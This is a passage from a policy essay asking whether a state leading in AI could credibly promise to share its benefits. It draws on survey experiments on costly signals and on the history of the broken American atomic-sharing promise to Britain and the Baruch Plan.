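A high sunk cost raised the rating by 0.85 compared with a costless threat, and a high tied-hands cost raised it by 0.46. Both differences are statistically significant. The 0.35 rise for installment costs is not, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time, but the high installment cost scored significantly above the low one. Quek suspects that people discount future costs.

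Low costs did not raise the ratings of any of these three signals. The low-cost threat scored slightly below the costless one each time, although the differences are small enough to be chance. Respondents knew that the scale went up to 10, so they may have concluded that a country accepting a cost of only 2 was not serious, as Fearon had suggested about half-hearted signals. Reducible costs, by contrast, raised the rating by 0.93 when low and by 1.84 when high, perhaps because people readily believe that a country will act to get its money back.

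If promises work the same way, a leader gains little from a token gift, but a modest deposit that it recovers by sharing might help. However, the experiment does not show that a deposit convinces people more than a penalty does. At zero cost, the threat has nothing behind it in any of the four versions, yet its ratings run from 3.11 to 4.45. Quek assigned people to the versions at random, so the wording probably caused much of this gap, which is almost three times the effect of a high tied-hands cost. Ratings for reducible costs rise most steeply partly because they start lowest, and at both higher cost levels they are within 0.15 of the ratings for tied hands.

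Quek also told respondents exactly what costs X had incurred and on what terms. The experiment therefore measures what people conclude once they know about a cost, not whether they could discover it themselves. X also doesn't grow stronger while Z waits, whereas an AI leader could, and that is the main reason to doubt its promise.

### Payments that receivers ignored

Survey respondents lose nothing by saying they believe a threat. In Quek's earlier experiments (2016), people played a signalling game with incentives attached to their choices. One group played online and another, drawn from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played in a laboratory. Quek randomly made some senders more resolved than others and let senders sink a cost to support a threat. The more resolved senders sank the cost more often, but receivers were equally likely to give in whether or not the sender had done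 so.

The payment in this game was 2 on a ten-point scale, so the result fits the later finding that small sunk costs add nothing. But the payment should have been large enough, because the game had a unique separating equilibrium in which paying would have revealed which type of opponent the receivers faced. The receivers apparently did not reason this way. A threat made without any payment deterred 51 percent of the internet players who received one and 56 percent of those in the laboratory. An AI leader could likewise make a payment that only a sincere leader would make and still fail to reassure a rival that does not infer sincerity from it.

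Other experiments are more encouraging. Quek reports that Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) gave people written scenarios and found that both sinking costs and tying hands can make a threat more credible. Very senior decision makers responded much as a national sample did, which matters because governments will judge an AI leader's promise. But reading about a signal in a survey is different from receiving one from an adversary. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) cites Yarhi-Milo's 2014 finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs than on an adversary's signals. A Chinese official who has spent a career distrusting American offers might agree that a signal is costly and still not change his mind.

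### Judging another country's politics

Takei and colleagues tested whether people can recognise audience costs in a foreign country. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,404 Americans about a Country A that objects to an American military base in a neighbouring state. Some respondents read that A's leader had threatened to remove the base by force, and others read that he had made no threat. In both versions he then did nothing. Respondents said whether they thought the people of Country A would approve of how he had handled the situation.

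American respondents expected foreigners' approval of their leader to be 28.6 percentage points lower when the leader had made an empty threat. They expected a drop of 27.1 points if Country A was a democracy and 30.0 points if it was a dictatorship, a difference that is not statistically significant. Before learning the outcome, they had also found the threat about equally credible from either kind of government.

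Takei and colleagues conclude that democratic and autocratic leaders can both tie their hands in this way. If that holds for promises, Beijing could use its domestic audience to support a promise as effectively as Washington could. But the result may instead mean that respondents paid little attention to a country's institutions. A government relying on a foreign leader's promise would need to consider that a dictator who loses approval may keep his job, so the same fall in approval can be a much smaller penalty for him than for a president facing an election.

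The Cuban Missile Crisis also gives reason for doubt. President Kennedy's televised speech announcing the blockade of Cuba is a standard example of a leader creating audience costs. Yet Takei and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not seriously consider American domestic politics. He paid more attention to military preparations. Quek recounts that shortly before Khrushchev proposed a settlement, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Such preparations are a reducible cost because they would reduce the harm to the United States if war came.

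The hospital report arrived with news that American forces had gone on higher alert and that the United States was about to intervene in Cuba, so nobody can say how much it contributed by itself. But Soviet agents could find it out without understanding American voters. For a promise to share AI, the equivalent might be computing capacity that the leader has already set aside for foreign users and that the other side can inspect.

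### When a government breaks a commitment to peace

Evidence on broken promises is scarcer and less consistent than evidence on empty threats. Yoder's claim that publics punish broken assurances weakly or not at all rests on a few experiments, which Takei (2025) summarises in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved more of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out of it. Quek found a similar penalty in 2017 for leaders who broke a commitment to peace. But when Takei and Paolino repeated the Levy study in 2023, they did not find the penalty.

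Yoder adds that even the two positive results come from acute crises, in which a leader makes an assurance about a specific dispute. He doubts that we can learn much from them about a state trying to reassure others of its general aims over many years. A promise to share AI benefits falls between these cases. It could specify an amount and a date, which would make a breach easier to recognise, but the date might be a decade away.

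Foreign audiences may react differently from domestic ones. In May 2024, Takei asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that either China or Japan announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half of the respondents also learned that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment, to a peaceful rise in China's case and to military restraint in Japan's. Since the buildup was the same for both groups, any difference in their reactions should come from the broken commitment.

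News that China had broken a commitment lowered respondents' belief in its future commitments by 0.40 on a four-point scale, and the share who said they would be likely to believe them fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, average belief fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share of believers fell by 5 points, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Respondents were thus harder on a rival than on an ally. This fits Yoder's doubt that allies would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a common rival.

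Takei also measured four other reactions. Respondents who learned of the broken commitment trusted the government concerned less, whether Chinese or Japanese, and were less supportive of Japan's change of policy. But their willingness to work with either government did not change significantly, and China did not suffer more than Japan on any of these measures. A government that breaks its word may therefore lose credibility without losing cooperation. Losing credibility alone might not deter an AI leader tempted to keep a large sum, whereas losing trade or supplies might. Takei leaves open whether the prospect of such losses makes a commitment more credible, as a penalty would have to do to work as a signal.

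### Power and a record of restraint

The experiment closest to an AI leader's situation varies the power of the state making the assurance. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, 2021) start from the premise that a threat works only if it comes with a believable promise not to punish those who comply. Like Yoder, they expect power to strengthen threats and weaken promises, in their case because a state that can easily win a war can come back with further demands.

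In a March 2018 experiment, 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. China offers peaceful relations if the United States agrees and threatens provocations against American forces if it refuses. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Respondents also read about an earlier deal in which China and Vietnam had divided another island chain. In one version China had kept to the deal for five years, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam for more.

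As Cebul and colleagues had predicted, a stronger China made more credible threats and less credible assurances, and a record of restraint made its assurances more credible. Takei estimates the effect of a bad record at about 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and this effect did not depend significantly on how powerful China was. Takei also notes a weakness in the design: in the scenario where China broke its deal, it had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression rather than to the broken deal.

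These results support the worry that an AI leader's promise loses credibility as the leader pulls ahead. They also suggest that keeping smaller promises early on could help. But the stronger side in the experiment has only regional superiority, and the United States can still fight back, so the experiment cannot show whether a good record would reassure anyone if the leader could ignore all resistance.

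The way reputation works is one reason to expect that it would not. Cebul and colleagues argue that a state can use its reputation as collateral, because it will need others to believe it in future disputes. That collateral is worth less to a state that expects to get its way without being believed. A good record can also show that a state has limited aims, but those aims may belong to a particular leader. Cebul and colleagues describe how the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck built a reputation for restraint after his victories over Austria and France. This reputation helped prevent an alliance between France and Russia for years, until his successors undermined it.

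Cebul and colleagues also give a modern case in which the weaker side accepted an assurance. In 2003, before dismantling his nuclear programme, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya sought and received assurances from the United States that it would not press for regime change. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against him, which they say arguably broke those assurances. The case shows that a state can believe a promise enough to give up a source of leverage, even when little will hold the promiser to it afterwards.

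### Allies that can leave

If voters may not punish a leading state for breaking its promise, the state could put its relations with its allies at stake instead. Yoder's condition that these allies have an alternative to the leading state matters here, because punishing that state usually hurts the punisher too.

Suppose a leader promises a partner AI access worth 10 a year and later cuts it to 4. If the partner's outside option, such as building its own systems or buying from another country, is worth 3, the partner will complain but stay. If the outside option is worth 6, the partner will leave, and the leader will lose whatever the partner was supplying. A leader that knows what the outside option is worth can cut the partner's share to just above that value without driving the partner away. The partner can therefore count on the value of its outside option, but not on the full 10.

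In Yoder's account, allies that lose faith in a state's protection may leave the alliance or take other steps, such as developing their own nuclear weapons. These steps take time, so an ally that wants its threat to be credible has to maintain its alternative while the leader is still keeping its word. A partner that gives up its own AI industry in exchange for a promised share also gives up its means of enforcing the promise, though keeping that industry may look disloyal.

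### Alliance treaties and Reiter's objection

*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser 2014) uses the record of real alliances to compare treaties, which stake a state's reputation, with nuclear weapons stationed abroad, which cost money whether or not a war comes. Quek lists the study among research that has produced mixed evidence on whether costly signals work.

The two signals are hard to separate in such a comparison. Quek points out that a nuclear base costs money to build and maintain but also brings the risk of accidents and of losing control of the weapons, which may impress an observer more. A base can also make abandoning the ally more politically damaging, which is a tied-hands effect. Takei and colleagues describe another problem with historical data: an opponent that finds a threat credible may give way before any crisis begins, so successful threats can be missing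 from the record. Fuhrmann and Sechser also study deterrence, which depends on whether others believe that a state will fight, and a treaty that convinces an enemy of this may not convince a partner that the state will share its wealth.

Reiter raises a more basic objection, which is that states rarely tie their hands, because they want to remain free to stay out of the wrong war. He argues that every alliance since 1945 includes flexible language that lets members judge for themselves whether staying out of a war would violate the treaty. Given this language, he finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty in that period. The absence of violations mostly shows that the promises demanded little. It also means that nobody has seen what would happen to a state that clearly violated one of these treaties.

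Reiter expects that states wanting to be believed will sink costs instead, because this makes a commitment more credible without reducing their freedom to stay out of a war. If AI leaders behave this way, they will readily announce payments but resist binding penalties. Rivals would then mainly receive the signal that does least to solve the commitment problem. When a leader does sign a binding agreement, its exceptions could matter more than the amount promised. For example, a clause that lets the leader alone decide when national security justifies suspending sharing could remove the penalty entirely.

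The best reply to Reiter begins with his own limit on the claim, which covers only commitments to go to war, where being unable to back out could mean national destruction. He does not claim that governments always prefer flexibility in other areas, and he expects them to accept tied hands more readily when they value credibility more than flexibility. He notes that scholars have explained policies such as fixed exchange rates and balanced-budget laws as ways of tying hands. Paying a share of AI revenue to a country that has become unfriendly would be unpopular and perhaps wasteful, but not usually catastrophic.

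This reply is convincing for moderate sums of money. It is less convincing for larger sums, and for advanced chips or model weights, which a hostile recipient could use against the leader. In those cases, a leader might value its freedom to stop sharing almost as highly as its freedom to stay out of a war.

Reiter's objection is also about what states are willing to do, not whether tied hands would work. He argues that states avoid some of these methods because they would make it damaging or impossible to go back on a commitment. A leader that accepted a large penalty with no escape clause would therefore be offering something states seldom offer, and the other side would have reason to take it seriously.

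Automatic penalties like those Patell and Guest discuss would face particular resistance. Reiter finds that states do not make their threats more credible by letting computers start a war, and that even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often described as a doomsday machine, did not let computers start one. Yoder counts giving up control over one's own response as a way to tie hands, and cites a 2026 study by Schwartz and Horowitz on automated nuclear systems, but this too concerns threats. A government that would never let a machine disable its weapons might still let a foreign bank release money on a fixed date, which would give up far less control. Reiter's evidence about war gives little reason to think states would refuse to do this.

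## The American promise of atomic cooperation with Britain, 1943–1958

Reiter's record of unbroken alliance treaties covers promises to fight. In 1943 and 1944, President Franklin Roosevelt made Britain a different kind of promise, to share the atomic technology the two countries were developing together. Within a year of the war's end, Congress made most of that sharing a crime, and broad exchange resumed only in 1958.

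Britain helped the American atomic project during the war, when the project could still use its help. The United States was to do its part afterwards, when it already had the plants, the engineers and the world's only atomic bombs. A partner that helps a leading AI state now and expects a share of the benefits later would be in a similar position.

### What Britain put in

Britain initially led the United States in atomic bomb research. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* recounts how Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists at Birmingham University, worked out in spring 1940 that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely efficient explosive. In July 1941 a committee of senior scientists set out the steps needed to build a bomb, and by September Prime Minister Winston Churchill and his military chiefs had accepted its advice to go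 ahead. American research at the time was less urgent and less organised, and Roosevelt's chief science advisers wondered whether to continue it.

Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell had already warned him that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself completely at that neighbour's mercy.

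A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". By then American officials were reluctant to let British scientists join, and Britain had to ask for a partnership it had refused when its knowledge was most valuable.

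Britain and the United States agreed to cooperate on atomic research at Quebec in August 1943. Britain merged its research into the Manhattan Project, sent a large team of scientists to North America, and gave up the chance to build its own plants during the war. Clement Attlee, who succeeded Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, later told President Harry Truman that Britain had concentrated on radar and jet propulsion because it believed the Americans would freely share what they learned. One member of Parliament complained that Britain had "handed over to America a great national asset" (Hansard, 1951).

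Britain's contribution was a sunk cost. Britain could not recover its scientists' time or the lost years, or take back the information it had given the Americans. British scientists did learn from the joint work during the war and took that knowledge home, but the contribution gave Britain no way to make the United States provide anything further.

### What Roosevelt promised

In the *Quebec Agreement*, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed on 19 August 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. Scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange information fully. The two countries would share information about designing, building and running large plants only under special arrangements, where these would help to finish the project as early as possible.

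The agreement's postwar terms offered Britain much less. Because the United States bore most of the burden of production, Churchill accepted that the president would set the terms on which Britain shared any industrial or commercial advantages. He disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". The United States would therefore decide what it owed, as promisers do under the flexibly worded alliance treaties that Reiter describes.

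Roosevelt went further at his home in Hyde Park, New York, on 19 September 1944. He and Churchill initialled an aide-mémoire, a written record of their conversation, stating that the two countries should continue cooperating fully on military and commercial uses of atomic energy after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to stop. Neither could therefore properly withdraw alone. But the aide-mémoire did not specify which designs or materials the United States would hand over, or what would happen if it stopped cooperating. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Churchill lost office three months later.

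According to Brown, Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the Hyde Park document. One original stayed with him and is now among his papers at Hyde Park, but after his death responsible American officials had no authenticated text, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a copy. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the document in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, a letter sent during the Potsdam conference of July 1945. Stimson therefore had the text before 1946, so the missing copy cannot by itself explain what the Truman administration did that year.

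Both of Roosevelt's promises were very weak attempts to tie American hands. Breaking them would harm the United States only if Britain could retaliate or if some other audience knew of the promises and objected.

### How the exchange ended

When the war ended, American officials told the British that they would stop sharing information until the governments made new arrangements. Attlee travelled to Washington to get the sharing resumed. On 16 November 1945 he, Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a short memorandum saying they desired "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy".

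The Combined Policy Committee, the joint body set up at Quebec, then tried to turn this sentence into an agreement. In a later State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson describes two American objections. The first was that the United Nations Charter might require the governments to register a new agreement, and the publicity could upset the UN talks on international control of atomic energy. The second was that Britain had announced plans for large reactors to make plutonium, and American officials did not want to help build them in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. The committee deadlocked on 15 April 1946.

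Truman recounts in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs, that he and Attlee took up the argument themselves. Attlee cabled the next day that full cooperation had to mean at least a full exchange of information and a fair division of materials. He argued that the engineering knowledge had naturally accumulated in the United States because wartime planners had put the large plants there. Truman replied on 20 April that the Quebec Agreement had not obliged the United States to provide plant designs after the war, and that the November memorandum had not changed this. He said that nobody had told him the memorandum was meant to create such a duty, and that he would not have signed it if they had.

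Truman's reading of the Quebec Agreement was defensible, since the agreement limited the sharing of information about large plants to what the wartime project needed. The Hyde Park document is harder to reconcile with his refusal. Truman's account of his exchange with Attlee discusses Quebec and the November memorandum but does not mention Hyde Park. Attlee sent a long rebuttal on 7 June, which Truman says he could not answer until Congress had acted.

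The Senate passed Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill on 1 June 1946, the House followed on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act, the United States could not exchange information about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act also restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power. Anyone who passed on such data to give a foreign nation an advantage could go to prison for up to twenty years, or be sentenced to death on a jury's recommendation if the aim was to injure the United States.

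American officials could therefore be punished for keeping Roosevelt's promise but not for breaking it. The Act allowed a later treaty approved by the Senate, or another agreement approved by Congress, to override it, but the wartime agreements did not qualify.

### Who knew, and who would have objected

Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, the year after it passed the Act, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper told officials late in 1947 that they had known of the agreement for some time, which is consistent with that date. Churchill told the Commons that he had shown McMahon the text on 8 January 1952 (Hansard, 1954). A few weeks after that date, The Spectator (1952) reported that a senator, evidently McMahon, regretted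 that Congress had framed the Act without full knowledge of the wartime agreements.

The Quebec Agreement was not entirely secret. The member of Parliament who complained in 1951 also said that he had given the Commons some details of it on 30 October 1945, seven months before the Senate passed McMahon's bill. But American legislators had no official text to consult, and the most visible dispute over the bill was about whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic weapons. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, describes that contest as sometimes bitter.

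Churchill believed that Congress had passed the Act because it did not know about the wartime cooperation. According to a University of Toronto Libraries exhibit, he planned in 1953 and 1954 to publish a history of that cooperation, hoping to persuade Congress to loosen the restrictions. McMahon's regret gives Churchill's belief some support, although he expressed it more than five years after the Act and it committed him to nothing.

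Secrecy removed any audience that might have punished Truman's breach of Roosevelt's promises, but the events of 1947 suggest that an informed Congress might not have taken Britain's side. According to Brown, the administration had to tell the congressional committee on atomic energy that the United States needed British consent to use the bomb, and that Britain was receiving half of the uranium shipped from the Belgian Congo while the American programme was critically short. Both facts displeased legislators who regarded the bomb as the ultimate guarantee of American security. Congress might therefore have objected more to the promises than to the breach.

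Canada was the other possible audience, since King had signed the November memorandum. Attlee urged King to take a strong position on its meaning, but King declined, according to Acheson (1946), *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*. The Canadian embassy pointed out only that Canada had given American officials full information about its work, including permanent access to its plant at Chalk River. American officials already had everything they wanted from Canada, and King chose not to quarrel with the United States for Britain's sake.

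The British government complained in private. In June 1947 Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told the American ambassador, Douglas, of a feeling in Britain that the United States had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. Douglas replied that the law prohibited a full exchange, as he reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*. British voters could not read an official text of the Quebec Agreement until 1954.

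### Politics, fear or calculation

In a debate recorded in Hansard (1953), Attlee said it was "very largely due to the action of the Senate" that an agreement could not be carried out. On this view, the administration meant to cooperate, but Congress, unaware of the promise, prevented it from doing so.

The order of events does not fully support him. American officials stopped supplying information when the war ended, and Truman refused Attlee's request in April 1946, before either house had passed the bill. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State (Acheson)* records that the British diplomat Roger Makins made this point to Dean Acheson early in 1947. Makins argued that the United States had owed Britain information until the Act took effect, had failed to provide it while free to do so, and could therefore still share what predated the Act. Acheson saw no possible legal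 basis for this. He also wanted to end the secret agreements and put relations on a basis that both governments could make public without embarrassment.

Security fears explain more of the timing. The leaders who met in Washington in November 1945 already knew of a Soviet spy network in Canada. The news became public in February 1946, while McMahon's bill was before Congress, and strengthened those who opposed any exchange with foreigners. The bill had originally offered some prospect of sharing scientific information, but before passing it Congress changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

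The fear had some basis. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project in Montreal, went to prison for spying. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, confessed in 1950 to passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy from 1944 to 1948, defected in 1951. Most of this came out after the Act, so it cannot explain the 1946 decision, but it shows that a sincere government could have had good reasons to stop sharing.

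Some evidence does suggest that the United States acted out of calculation. An essay from Hillsdale College calls the Act an attempt to make the American atomic monopoly permanent. Attlee complained that American officials were still willing to cooperate on raw materials, where the United States gained a great deal, but much less willing where Britain would benefit. This is how a leader would behave if it shared only where it still needed something.

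No document cited here shows Truman or Roosevelt planning to take Britain's help and then refuse payment. More likely, a new president who had not made the promise interpreted it narrowly at a time when spies, UN negotiations and congressional politics all gave him reasons to do so. The result for Britain would have been the same either way. An exploiter in Patell and Guest's model breaks the promise because it gains from doing so, but here a government that may have been sincere also stopped sharing, because keeping the promise had become inconvenient and it faced no penalty for stopping.

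### Britain's remaining hold: uranium

Britain still had uranium ore that the United States needed. In July 1946 the two governments had agreed to split new supplies equally. The British programme was small, so ore piled up in Britain while the American programme went short. In November 1947 American officials decided to reopen negotiations, and four of the five aims Arneson lists concerned uranium. The officials wanted Britain's stockpile, more of the Congo's output, limits on storage in Britain, and British help in buying from South Africa. The fifth aim was to tidy up the wartime agreements.

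Britain was also negotiating from weakness. It was nearly bankrupt and badly needed long-term American aid to Europe, which the subject heading of Forrestal's memorandum links to the atomic agreements.

The two governments reached a new understanding, known as the modus vivendi, on 7 January 1948. It replaced the Quebec Agreement and so ended the British veto over American use of the bomb. From then on the United States received most of the available ore, and British stocks fell to what current operations required. In return, the two governments agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. Arneson concedes that the United States shared less than Britain wanted.

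Britain had gained more by bargaining with uranium than by appealing to its wartime contribution, because it could still withhold the uranium. But it repeated its earlier mistake on a smaller scale. It gave up its veto and handed over the ore, while American officials still decided how much information to release in each area. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain pressed for complete collaboration. By then, Brown observes, the United States had achieved its aims under the modus vivendi, and Fuchs's exposure in February 1950 ended the small remaining chance of a joint programme.

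### Why sharing returned in 1958

Britain had meanwhile decided to build its own bomb. At a secret meeting in January 1947, Bevin argued that the country must not accept an American monopoly. The wartime work helped. Makins told Acheson that Britain already knew as much as the United States about constructing, dropping and detonating atomic bombs. The United States could not take this knowledge back, even if it withheld further help. Makins said Britain's practical difficulties lay in building and running plants. Some of these difficulties might each delay work by six months or more.

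Churchill, back in office, tried in January 1952 to recover the original promise. He expected to shame the Truman administration into granting Britain a reasonable share of something he believed owed so much to British initiative and science. He achieved nothing tangible, and roughly ten years after Britain's contribution began, it still gave the country no bargaining power.

Britain's first atomic test in October 1952 did not reopen the exchange either. The United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device the following month, so Britain was behind again. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, thought the Act unreasonable towards allies, but Britain saw few practical benefits at first. An amendment of October 1951, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951), had already allowed some restricted information to go abroad, and Congress revised the Act more extensively in 1954.

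Closer cooperation began in areas where Britain had forces to contribute. In summer 1956 the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans as British bombers entered service with a few atomic weapons. The two governments also tentatively agreed to base American Thor missiles in Britain. The Suez crisis, in which the United States opposed the British and French attack on Egypt, interrupted these talks, but they resumed early in 1957.

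The Soviet Union launched the first Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and many Americans felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Harold Macmillan, Britain's new prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower proposing that the two countries pool their efforts. The two leaders met in Washington later that month and issued a declaration promising a new start in nuclear cooperation. Britain carried out its first successful hydrogen bomb test in November. Congress then changed the law to permit fuller exchange with allies that had made substantial progress on their own atomic weapons. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and from 4 August it allowed them to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information.

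Sputnik best explains the timing. Britain had had its own atomic bomb for five years without obtaining such a deal, and Eisenhower had committed himself before Britain's hydrogen bomb test succeeded. Alliance needs alone cannot explain the timing, because American bombers had used British bases since 1948. Britain in particular benefited because its weapons programme met the new legal condition, gave it something to exchange, and meant that withholding information would no longer keep it from becoming a nuclear power.

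The 1958 agreement was therefore a new bargain between countries that needed each other again, rather than a delayed fulfilment of the 1944 promise. In the model's terms, the gains from cooperation had risen and the gains from withholding had fallen. Britain's outside option mattered, as it does for any ally that wants to punish a breach, but building it took over a decade of heavy spending.

### What Britain could see and what still bound the United States

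In 1944 Churchill had a document with Roosevelt's initials on it and reason to think that Roosevelt meant what it said. He had no good way to tell that Roosevelt would keep it from his own government, or how Roosevelt's successor and Congress would treat it. The British could judge Roosevelt's sincerity much better than the American state's commitment. They might have learned more by asking for congressional approval, but that would have exposed a secret wartime weapon.

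Once the United States no longer needed British science, almost nothing obliged it to share. The American need for uranium gave Britain some leverage until early 1948. After that, Britain had little until its own weapons and the Soviet threat made it useful to the United States again.

Britain was in an easier position than a rival facing an AI leader would be. It lost time, money and status when the United States broke its promise, but its survival was not threatened, because it was an ally and had little reason to fear an American attack. The Soviet Union, which received separate American offers in these years, had much more to fear from an American monopoly.

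That monopoly also lasted only four years before the Soviet Union ended it, and Britain tested its own bomb seven years after the war. An AI leader whose advantage kept growing might never need its former partner again, and the partner might not be able to catch up by itself. On the other hand, Roosevelt's promise was unusually weak because it was secret and vague about what was owed, and it carried no penalty. Its failure is little evidence about how a promise would fare if a legislature had approved it and the partner could still impose a penalty for breaking it.

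## American offers to the Soviet Union: the Baruch Plan and the Marshall Plan

In the spring of 1946, while Truman was refusing to give Attlee the designs of American atomic plants, American officials were preparing to offer atomic knowledge to an international body that would include the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, a financier and longtime presidential adviser, presented the offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. On 5 June 1947, Secretary of State George Marshall proposed that the United States help pay for Europe's recovery, and he did not exclude the Soviet Union.

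The Soviet Union turned down both offers, which would have required the United States to make its sacrifices at different times. Under the Baruch Plan, it would give up its bombs and its secrets later, after other states had accepted controls. The Marshall Plan meant spending billions of dollars within a few years, with little prospect of getting the money back.

### Baruch's order of steps

According to *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, thought the atomic lead would last three or four years at most and that only an international agreement could prevent secret research and surprise attacks. Their thinking shaped the State Department's Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely designed. Baruch turned the report into a formal American proposal.

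Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives the text of his speech. Baruch wanted an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security, and to inspect and license the rest. The system would come into effect in stages:

1. While governments negotiated the treaty, the United States would release only the information they needed to understand its proposals.
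2. After they had ratified the treaty and created the Authority, the United States would supply the further information that the Authority needed to do its work.
3. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, bring them under its control, and run every plant that made dangerous amounts of bomb material. Its inspectors would have access to every country. The United States would hand over control of its own atomic activities as each stage required.
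4. Once the controls were working and punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The Authority would then hold all the know-how for producing atomic energy.

Baruch made the American contribution "subject of course to our constitutional processes", which meant the Senate would have to approve the treaty. The contribution also depended on the controls becoming fully effective. He left the rules for moving from one stage to the next to be set in the Authority's charter, so in June 1946 nobody in Moscow could tell who would decide whether the controls met that standard.

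Baruch was much firmer about punishment. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto action against itself. He demanded that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, because a violator might have a bomb before the Security Council finished debating.

### The Soviet reply

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) that put disarmament first. An Australian cable, *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, reported its main terms. States would promise not to use atomic weapons and would forbid anyone to make or keep them. They would also destroy all existing stocks within three months, which would affect only the United States because no other state had any.

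According to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, each state would also have six months to pass laws that severely punished violations. The courts of a country that secretly built a bomb would therefore have to punish their own government. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) reported the objection that the plan banned the weapons but provided for no inspection or sanctions unless the Security Council agreed to them, which seemed unlikely.

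The table shows how each order would have divided the risk.

| | What the Soviet Union would do | What the United States would do | Who would lose most if the other side stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan, early stages** | Reveal its uranium deposits, admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project | Release some information, begin to hand over its plants and keep its bombs | The Soviet Union |
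| **Baruch Plan, final stage** | Remain under inspection | Give up its bombs and its remaining secrets | The United States, although it could rebuild quickly |
| **Soviet convention, first three months** | Promise not to build bombs | Destroy its bombs | The United States |
| **Soviet convention, afterwards** | Pass a law and discuss controls | Pass a law and discuss controls | The United States, if the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret |

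Under Baruch's sequence of steps, the Soviet Union would have given up its outside option, the bomb project that Stalin had made a crash programme in August 1945, before it received anything comparable. If the United States had then declared the controls inadequate and kept its bombs, the Soviet Union would have lost time it could not recover. Inspectors would also have learned the locations of the main Soviet industrial sites, which would have helped anyone planning to bomb them.

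Destroying its bombs first, as the Soviet Union proposed, would have been less dangerous for the United States than it looks, because American engineers would still have known how to build more. Baruch estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing. But the United States was demobilising its army. OSTI's *International Control*, from the US Energy Department's history of the Manhattan Project, explains that American officials saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe and refused to surrender the atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

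### What would have punished the United States

In his speech, Baruch proposed penalties for offences that included possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. This was a real attempt to tie American hands, because the rules would eventually have applied to the United States, which would have lost its veto in atomic matters along with everyone else.

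The Baruch Plan would have tied American hands, but late and loosely. An American bomb would have become illegal only once the controls were working, and the plan listed no penalty for taking too long to agree that they were. Until then the United States would have been the only state with atomic bombs, so it is hard to see who could have forced it to proceed. It would also have lost less than the Soviet Union by giving up the veto, because most UN members at the time tended to vote with the United States.

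The plan contained one safeguard for the Soviet Union, though Baruch presented it as a danger. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. Baruch warned that a state that seized a plant on its own soil might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The Soviet Union could have threatened to seize the plants on its soil if it caught the United States cheating. This kind of safeguard does not depend on a court or a majority vote, and an AI leader could offer a similar one by placing computing capacity in other countries. But the Soviet Union would have gained this safeguard only after the stage in which it was most exposed.

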